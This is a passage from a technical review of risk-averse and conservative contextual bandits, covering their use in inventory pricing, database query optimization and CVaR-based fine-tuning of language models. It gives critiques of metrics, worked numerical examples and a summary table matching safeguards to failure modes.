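The claim holds for all three pricing tests and for London, but it fails for Chicago and Washington, where profit fell by a larger percentage than the frequency of unsold stock. The paper instead reports how often the stock sold out, which rose by 150 percent in Chicago and makes the fall in profit there seem small by comparison.

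Neither frequency is a good measure of tail risk. One idle bicycle counts as much as a hundred, and a manager who stocked almost nothing would nearly always sell out but earn very little. The expectile of profit would be more informative, but the paper reports it only for the pricing tests, so it is unclear how much protection the Chicago policy gained by giving up 42 percent of profit.

The risk-neutral learner was also a weak baseline. Stocking one more bicycle pays off if the chance of renting it is above one third, so the most profitable policy would sell out in about a third of periods. The risk-neutral learner sold out in 20 percent of periods in Chicago, 19 percent in Washington and 29 percent in London, so it tended to stock too much. In Washington, the risk-averse learner started with small stocks and increased them gradually. Some of the difference between the two learners may come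 from how they explored rather than from their objectives.

### Slow queries in a database

The last data set contains 48,681 queries from Scope, Microsoft's large-scale data processing system. Each query has recorded results for 2 to 22 optimizer configurations, with a median of three. The context is information about the query, the action is a configuration, and the reward is the fractional change in performance compared with the default. A "regression" here means a query that runs worse than it would under the default, not the statistical method.

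Farsang and colleagues varied q and plotted the average improvement over all queries against the average slowdown among the queries that got slower. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 cut that slowdown by more than half and kept almost all of the improvement. This is the paper's best result, and it comes from the application that motivated the work.

The slowdown figure averages only over queries that got slower, so it doesn't show how many there were. If one query slows by 50 percent and nine others then slow by 2 percent each, the average slowdown drops from 50 to 6.8 percent, although nothing has improved. The average is also a poor measure of the worst cases, such as the hundredfold slowdowns that Marcus and colleagues called a tail catastrophe. Reporting the number of slowed queries and the slowdown of the worst 1 percent would fill both gaps.

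For every run with an extremely risk-averse setting (q below 0.0001), some other setting had both a higher average improvement and a smaller average slowdown. The earlier regret bound for finite classes grows with $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is about 100 at q = 0.0001. Fewer than 50,000 queries give a learner far too little data to optimize for a q this small.

### What runs in production

Operators care about individual slow queries because people and other programs depend on each job finishing on time. Zhang and colleagues explain that Scope's users expect consistent behaviour, and that an unexpected slowdown can lead to an incident ticket that an engineer has to investigate. When a learned system has changed many optimizer rules at once, finding the cause of a slowdown is almost impossible.

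A learner can improve the tail without using a risk measure. Bao, a research system built by Marcus and colleagues, chooses among 48 bundles of hints by Thompson sampling and predicts ordinary performance. On one cloud machine, the 99th-percentile running time fell from 130 seconds with PostgreSQL's own optimizer to under 20 seconds with Bao, while the median improved by less than 5 percent. In another test, on 113 queries it had not trained on, Bao slowed three by less than 3 seconds each and sped up ten by more than 20 seconds each.

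Bao could do this because slow queries took up a large share of the total running time, so reducing the total meant speeding up those queries first. The mean is a poor measure of tail risk when extreme losses are too rare to affect it much, or when small gains on all the other jobs outweigh them.

Microsoft then adapted the idea to Scope. *Steering Query Optimizers* (Negi, Interlandi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on workloads with 150,000 jobs a day. Scope's optimizer has 256 rules, which allow too many combinations to try them all, so the team sampled 1,000 configurations for each job and ran the ten that looked best. The search found large improvements but used a lot of computing resources, and slowdowns were still hard to predict.

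The production system, QO-Advisor, was on by default when Zhang and colleagues described it in 2022. It runs offline once a day on recurring jobs, which make up more than 60 percent of all jobs. Its bandit suggests at most one rule change per job. The system recompiles each job with the suggested change and drops the suggestion if the estimated cost goes up. It then runs some of the remaining jobs in a test environment before a second model screens the changes.

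The bandit in QO-Advisor learns from the optimizer's estimated cost, because rerunning even a small share of Scope's jobs would be too expensive. Replacing its squared error with an expectile would therefore protect only against high estimated costs. A plan with a low estimated cost can still run very slowly, so the team needed the test runs and the second model.

None of these papers documents a risk-averse bandit in live use. In *Mitigating Tail Catastrophe in Steered Database Query Optimization with Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits*, a workshop version of their paper, Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang (2023) apply the method to a scenario from a production system but don't report deploying it, though an unpublished deployment is possible.

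### Training a language model on its worst responses

Fine-tuning a language model can be treated as a contextual bandit problem with an enormous set of actions. The prompt is the context and the whole response is the action. A reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgments or to classify text, scores the response. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

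Unlike in the earlier problems, the trainer can generate and score many responses to the same prompt, and so can directly observe the tail within a context, which here means the lowest scores. Another difference is that the randomness comes from the language model's choice of words, because the reward model gives each response a fixed score.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to this problem in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Their method generates a response to each prompt in a batch and updates the model using only the lowest-scoring responses. It starts with the full batch and gradually narrows the selection to the worst share τ, a schedule Greenberg and colleagues devised to counter blindness to success. Because the method selects from the whole batch, it targets population risk and concentrates on the prompts that lead to bad responses.

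Risk-averse training was tested on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, in three tasks. One was to complete film reviews positively, and the other two were to continue different kinds of internet text without toxicity. On the reviews with the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The last two figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The risk-averse version also did better on both toxicity tasks. With GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the review scores were −1.51 after ordinary RLHF and −1.11 after risk-averse training, from a single run.

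These are average scores on the hardest prompts, so a model that occasionally gave a terrible response to one of them could still score well. A high score also doesn't guarantee a sensible response. One prompt was a review that called the film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment classifier scored this continuation 0.69 and the ordinary RLHF model's −1.50.

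### One model with an adjustable level of caution

A company might want a cautious model for medical questions and a less cautious one for creative writing. Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a separate model for each tail fraction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes the tail fraction τ as an input, so the operator can change τ without retraining.

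The preferred design adds five small sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, and a small network mixes them according to τ. This adds about 1 percent to the size of a 70-million-parameter model and 8 percent to its training time. Describing τ in the prompt instead gave weaker control.

The training target is the average of the per-prompt CVaRs. As in the two-regression method for CVaR, a separate network predicts a threshold $c$ for each prompt and τ. A response with score $G$ then produces the training signal

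$$c-\frac{(c-G)_+}{\tau}.$$

With τ = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, a response that scores 0.9 has a signal of 0.5, and one that scores 0.3 has a signal of −0.5. All responses above the threshold have the same signal, so training mainly moves probability away from those below it.

The score $G$ is the reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\eta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

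where $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, π is the new model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original one and η sets the strength of the penalty.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that in principle this objective has the same solution at every τ. The policy that maximises the average of $G$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$. Substituting this into the formula gives

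$$G(x,y)=\eta\log\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\eta},$$

which doesn't depend on $y$. Every response to a given prompt then has the same $G$, so its CVaR equals its mean. The average of the worst scores can never exceed the overall average, which is already at its maximum, so no other policy has a better CVaR at any τ.

The τ setting would therefore do nothing if the model could represent every policy and training were perfect. Any effect must come from the limits of the model and its training. Caution may still help because of those limits, but the objective itself contains no trade-off between the tail and the average.

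### How well did the adjustable model work?

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70M on film reviews, on toxic text and on Safe-RLHF, a set of prompts covering 19 categories of harm. They trained it at τ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the worst share τ of the scores. On Safe-RLHF, the score is the negative of a harmfulness model's output:

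| Model | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Method of Chaudhary and colleagues, trained at τ = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Same method, trained at τ = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Same method, blending two trained models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| Same method, a separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
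| Single adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separate models, as Liu and colleagues set out to show, and clearly beats blending the outputs of two models trained at nearby levels. The table also shows a large benefit from training on the tail. The model trained at τ = 0.9, the closest to ordinary RLHF, does much worse at τ = 0.2. On film reviews, it scored 0.29 at that level, below the original model's 0.52.

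The case for an adjustable level is weaker. The model trained once at τ = 0.1 comes within 0.06 of the adjustable model at every test level, while scores vary by about 0.2 between training runs. The toxicity results show the same pattern. The only noticeable gap is on film reviews, 0.79 against 0.90 at τ = 0.8, which is still smaller than the variation between runs. On these tasks, an operator could use the most cautious model everywhere and lose little by these measures, as the calculation above suggests.

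The comparison with the earlier method may not be entirely fair. Liu and colleagues describe that method as optimising the tail for each prompt, but its published algorithm takes the worst responses from the whole batch. A test that scores each prompt separately favours a model trained on each prompt separately. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' own method, when trained separately for each level, usually beat the earlier one.

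Larger models gave similar results. At τ = 0.2, the adjustable version scored 8.54 with Pythia-70M, 8.61 with Pythia-2.8B and 8.68 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M and should be far better at answering questions, but the score measures only harmfulness. A model that declined every request could do well.

To check the reward models, Liu and colleagues asked another language model, Gemma 4 31B, to rate the safety of the responses. On Safe-RLHF, the separate models won 52 to 56 percent of comparisons with the adjustable model, and the blended models won 23 to 31 percent. This supports the ranking in the table, but the judge is also a model, and the team acknowledges that it still needs human ratings.

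The tests also don't measure the rare, severe responses that motivate the work. At τ = 0.2, the smallest tail fraction in the main comparison, the score averages the worst 13 of 64 responses. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in a thousand responses, 94 percent of 64-response samples will not contain one.

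## When does controlling the measured tail fail to protect a system?

The case for a tail-aware learner rests on four premises:

- Rare, large losses matter more to users and operators than the average does.
- These losses show up in the number that the learner records.
- The learner sees enough of them to estimate the tail.
- Future losses resemble past ones.

The premise that rare losses matter most is sometimes false. The firm from the earlier example, which pays every bill from one account, is better off with action B despite the disasters, though even that firm needs protection from a single loss large enough to bankrupt it. The premise usually holds in the applications that motivate the field, and the other three premises fail more often.

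### What the recorded loss leaves out

Microsoft's query-optimizer bandit learned from estimated cost instead of running time, and a sentiment classifier rewarded a language model for praising a film that the review had just called awful. A risk measure would have controlled the tail of the estimated cost or the classifier's score, but might not have reduced the real harm.

Scaling losses to lie between 0 and 1 can also hide harm. Suppose a database team assigns a loss of 1 to every query that takes ten minutes or more. An eleven-minute query then counts the same as one that blocks the system for a day. If one setting causes eleven-minute queries 5 percent of the time and another causes day-long outages 4 percent of the time, every monotone risk measure rates the second at least as good, provided their other losses are the same. Raising the cap to a day fixes the ranking but gives every query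 under ten minutes a loss below 0.007, and small prediction errors are larger than the differences between losses in that range.

Controlling the tail of an imperfect loss still prevents the disasters that the loss records, and a team can add other harms to the loss once it knows about them. But someone may not notice a harm until long after the learner began causing it.

### Seeing disasters usually means causing them

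If an action has caused no disaster in $n$ independent trials, its disaster rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand clean trials are consistent with one disaster in every 3,300. Estimating a narrow tail also takes far more data than estimating a mean. Data from similar contexts, old logs and test environments can help. Without these sources, the learner can count only disasters that have happened to real people.

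Regret bounds don't prevent this. In the earlier example with three actions and q = 0.2, the bound on total regret over 10,000 rounds was about 1,200. If the worst action's expectile is 0.8 above the best action's, the learner could play the worst action 1,500 times, all at the start, and stay within that bound. These plays are acceptable in the theory because each loss is at most 1, so enough good rounds can always outweigh a bad one.

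Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, drop that assumption and assume instead that the learner has an action that is always safe. They point out that some replacement is necessary because, if one of two unfamiliar actions brings an unlimited gain and the other an unlimited loss, no learner can do better than guessing.

### Learning when to abstain

In each round of the model, the agent sees an input, a list of $n$ numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives 0. Committing means following a previously trained policy, which gains at most 1 but can lose any amount. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is, and committing at the origin is profitable on average. The mean payoff of committing differs between two inputs by at most $L$ times the distance between them, so it can worsen only gradually.

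Over $T$ rounds, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a ball of radius $\log T$ around the origin and divides it into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
2. If the input falls outside these cubes, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it commits, unless earlier results in the same cube already show with high confidence that committing there loses on average. From then on it always abstains in that cube.

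Only step 2 makes the algorithm cautious. Inside the ball, it commits when it is unsure whether committing is the better choice. With one feature, $L=1$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the ball has a radius of 9.2 and contains about 400 cubes. A commit near the edge can lose about 9 on average. With the usual constant in the confidence bound, the algorithm commits about 80 times in a cube with a mean loss of 1 before it stops committing there.

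The expected regret is of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}+T\cdot P(\text{input lies beyond } \log T),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and constants in the first term. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round goes to zero, but slowly. Halving the first term's contribution takes about 8 times as many rounds with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with ten. The second term is the price of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can always avoid it: if every input lies at distance $T$, a single commit might lose about $LT$, while never committing might forgo a gain of $T$.

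They also prove that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The proof requires inputs whose average distance from the origin is infinite. If that average is finite, the expected loss from the first commit is at most $L$ times that average, so the theorem is narrower than the general warning against exploration.

The algorithm has to know $L$ and the noise level, and the inputs must be drawn independently from a fixed distribution. $L$ is the hardest of these to justify. A drug that is harmless at one dose may be fatal at a slightly higher one, and if the true $L$ is five times the assumed value, the possible loss at the edge of the ball is also five times larger than assumed. The radius also grows with $T$. Over a million rounds it is 13.8 instead of 9.2, so a longer deployment lets the agent risk larger single losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge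 that in their model any error stops being catastrophic once $T$ is large enough. That may suit a trading firm, but not a clinical trial, where a patient's death is just as serious however long the trial runs.

Although the paper's subtitle includes "risk-sensitive", the paper defines regret using mean rewards and assumes that the noise around the mean has light tails. Catastrophes in this model come from unfamiliar inputs. On a familiar input, the algorithm would keep committing to a gamble like B if its mean were positive, so it complements a tail objective rather than replacing one. It also needs a safe way to do nothing. A database can use its default plan, but withholding treatment from a sick patient causes losses too.

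### A limit instead of an objective

Many companies already have a policy that works reasonably well. A conservative bandit may explore only as long as its total performance stays close to that baseline. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, require that after every round $t$

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} f^*(x_i,a_i)\le(1+s)\sum_{i=1}^{t} f^*(x_i,b_i),$$

where $f^*$ is the true mean loss, $b_i$ is the action the baseline would choose and $s$ is the allowance, such as 0.1 for 10 percent.

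Their algorithm draws an action by inverse gap weighting and then runs a safety check. It adds the predicted losses of its exploring rounds (including the new one), the known losses of its baseline rounds, and a margin for prediction error. It plays the action if the total is within the limit and the baseline otherwise. The limit holds in every round with high probability, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{KTR}+KR/s$, where the second term comes from the rounds spent on the baseline. The method assumes realizability, known baseline losses, and a baseline whose loss is never close to zero. An earlier version for linear models, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), checks the limit against the worst parameters that fit the data, and its extra regret doesn't grow with $T$.

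The safety check uses a large margin, equal to $16\sqrt{m(R+\log(4/\delta))}$ after $m$ exploring rounds, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. If the baseline is action A, with a loss of 0.15, and the allowance is 10 percent, each round adds 0.015 to the extra loss the learner is permitted. With 20 candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the margin after 100 exploring rounds is about 515. If the explored actions are about as good as the baseline, the learner needs about 34,000 rounds in total before the permitted extra loss reaches that margin. A team could use a constant smaller than 16, but the proof would no longer apply.

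This limit is on the mean, so it doesn't control the tail. B's mean loss is lower than A's, so a learner with A as its baseline could play B forever, with a disaster every twenty rounds, and stay well within the limit. The limit is also cumulative. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes baseline rounds as building up a budget for later exploration. With a 10 percent allowance, a thousand rounds of A build up 15 units, enough for 17 rounds with a certain loss of 1 if the margin is ignored. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter limit that applies to each round separately, so good rounds can't offset bad ones, but it still concerns expected rewards.

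A limit can apply to a tail measure instead. *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (2020) rules out any action whose CVaR exceeds a threshold. Suppose the learner then picks the remaining action with the lowest mean. At τ = 0.10, B has a CVaR of 0.525, so a threshold of 0.6 allows both actions and the learner picks B for its lower mean. A threshold of 0.5 excludes B. A learner that minimises CVaR picks A either way, even if the users would have accepted B's tail. A limit therefore suits someone who can say how much risk is acceptable. It can also reveal that no available action is good enough, whereas minimising an objective always selects an action.

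The learner can enforce a tail limit only after it has estimated the tail. For that paper's algorithm, the bound on how often the learner plays an action that breaks the limit grows with $\log T$ and with the inverse square of the amount by which the action exceeds the limit. The method therefore involves some violations during learning. Deb and colleagues can guarantee a limit from the start because they assume the baseline's losses are already known.

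### Three different things called risk

Papers on CVaR and learning can have very different aims because CVaR can apply to three sources of uncertainty. The earlier sections' measures mostly concern randomness in outcomes. B's disasters remain a risk in this sense even if the learner knows exactly how often they happen.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* applies CVaR to the learner's uncertainty about the environment. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible models and scores each action by its average value under the least favourable ones. This pessimism shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observations.

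For B, whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.207, the score after $n$ plays at τ = 0.10 is roughly

$$0.0975+1.755\times\frac{0.207}{\sqrt n}.$$

This is above A's 0.15 until about 48 plays and below it afterward. This temporary caution is useful when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world, since the main danger there is a wrong model. It doesn't help a user who faces a gamble that the learner has modeled perfectly.

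The total regret of a learning run is also random, and it can be much larger than its average. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study context-free algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible, in proportion to $\log T$. They show that, for most continuous reward distributions, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$. Very large regret usually occurs because the best action does badly in its first few trials and the algorithm then rarely chooses it.

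For example, suppose every loss is 0 or 1, and the probability of a loss of 1 is 0.1 for the best action and 0.2 for the other. The best action starts with $k$ losses in a row with probability $0.1^k$. An algorithm that explores as little as possible then tries it again only when a rate below 0.2 is plausible, which requires $0.2^k$ to be at least $1/t$ in round $t$. It therefore avoids the action until about round $5^k$. Six losses at the start have a probability of one in a million and keep the algorithm from using the best action for about 15,600 rounds. The chance of neglecting the best action for $x$ rounds therefore falls like $x^{-1.43}$.

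This is faster than $1/x$. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) shows that the class of all distributions on a bounded range lacks the property behind the $1/x$ result, so for losses between 0 and 1, the tail of regret may be lighter than Fan and Glynn's headline result suggests. In either case, the remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn find that doubling the exploration makes the probability fall at least as fast as $1/x^2$. They also find that expected regret can grow almost in proportion to $T$ if the algorithm is designed for too small a variance.

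Inverse gap weighting explores much more than these algorithms do, and Foster and Rakhlin's regret bound holds with high probability. A simple lemma turns such bounds into bounds on the CVaR of regret. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, show that if regret exceeds $B$ with probability at most δ and can never exceed $T$, its CVaR is at most

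$$B+\frac{\delta T}{\tau}.$$

Setting δ = τ/T makes the second term 1. High-probability bounds usually grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so this protection costs little.

Lower bounds on the CVaR of regret also depend only weakly on the tail fraction τ. *Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) proves that, for two actions with normally distributed rewards, the CVaR of regret over $T$ rounds is at least of order $\sqrt T$ on some mixture of problems. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger bound, of order $\sqrt{KT\log(1/\tau)}$ for a fixed number of actions $K$. With two actions, a noise level of 1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 32 at τ = 0.05 and 59 at τ = 0.001. Making the tail fifty times narrower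 therefore less than doubles the bound, whereas the unavoidable regret for CVaR of the losses would rise about sevenfold.

The tail in these lower bounds covers both unlucky runs and unlucky draws of the problem itself. It describes the risk to a team that launches a learner once. If the learner quickly settles on B, its regret under the mean criterion is small in nearly every run, so the team faces little of this risk even though users keep having disasters.

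### When the losses drift

A tail can change a lot while the average barely moves. If B's disaster rate rises from 1 to 2 percent, its mean loss rises by 0.0095, but its CVaR at τ = 0.05 rises from 0.24 to 0.43. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) proves that an average change of ε in the losses can move CVaR by at most ε/τ, and this example reaches that maximum.

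Such a change is also hard to notice. In 300 plays, the expected number of disasters rises from three to six, but six or more would still occur about 8 percent of the time at the old rate. Discarding old data helps the learner adapt to the change but leaves it with fewer disasters to learn from.

A tail-aware learner can tolerate some drift. Farsang and colleagues' guarantee allows contexts to arrive in any order, so it still holds when the mix of customers changes, as long as each action's risk in each context stays the same and the regression class is correctly specified. If the risk itself changes, the guarantee no longer applies. A conservative bandit has a similar weakness because its safety check relies on baseline losses that may be out of date.

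Wang and colleagues let the losses and the tail fraction change over time, and compare the learner with the best decision for each round. Let $V$ be the total change in both. If the learner can observe how each loss would respond to a small change in its decision, the regret is of order $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$. If it sees only the losses, the regret is of order $T^{4/5}V^{1/5}$. In both cases, the average regret goes to zero if $V$ grows more slowly than $T$. A tail fraction that moves in only one direction adds at most 1 to $V$, although the constant on that part of the bound grows with $1/\tau^2$.

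These results don't transfer easily to contextual bandits. Their setting has no contexts, the loss must be a convex function of the decision, and the learner observes many losses for the same decision in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, the two rates require roughly 460 and 1,600 observations per round, though in a simulation of parking prices both methods tracked a change in target occupancy with only eight observations per round. The simulation also raises the risk level from 0.5 to 0.8 to represent greater caution, but in the algorithm's formula this widens the tail and makes the learner less cautious.

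### Which safeguard suits which failure?

| Failure | Suitable safeguard | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rare bad luck in familiar contexts | Risk objective | A loss that records the harm, and enough disasters in the data |
| A known level of harm that nobody should exceed | Limit on the tail | An agreed threshold and data on each action |
| A new policy that does worse than the old one while learning | Limit relative to a baseline | Known, current baseline losses |
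| Unfamiliar inputs where one error can't be undone | Abstention | A safe default and a measure of unfamiliarity |
| Harm that the recorded loss misses | Human check | Reviewers with time and information |

A database can combine several of these protections. The bandit can minimise an expectile on recurring queries, use the default plan on queries unlike any it has seen, and stop exploring when total running time rises too far above the default plan's. The system has to check whether a query is unfamiliar before running a plan chosen with the risk objective, because a check made afterwards is too late to prevent a loss on that query.

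Human review is the only safeguard in the table that doesn't depend on the recorded loss, since a person can see that a response makes no sense even when a classifier gives it a high score. It is also the hardest to scale, since sending 1 percent of 150,000 daily jobs to engineers would mean 1,500 reviews a day. Liaw and Plaut describe earlier algorithms that request help from a human mentor only in unfamiliar or risky situations. This reduces the number of reviews but misses familiar cases in which the algorithm can't detect the harm. A team can catch some of those cases by also reviewing a small random sample of decisions that the system classified as safe.
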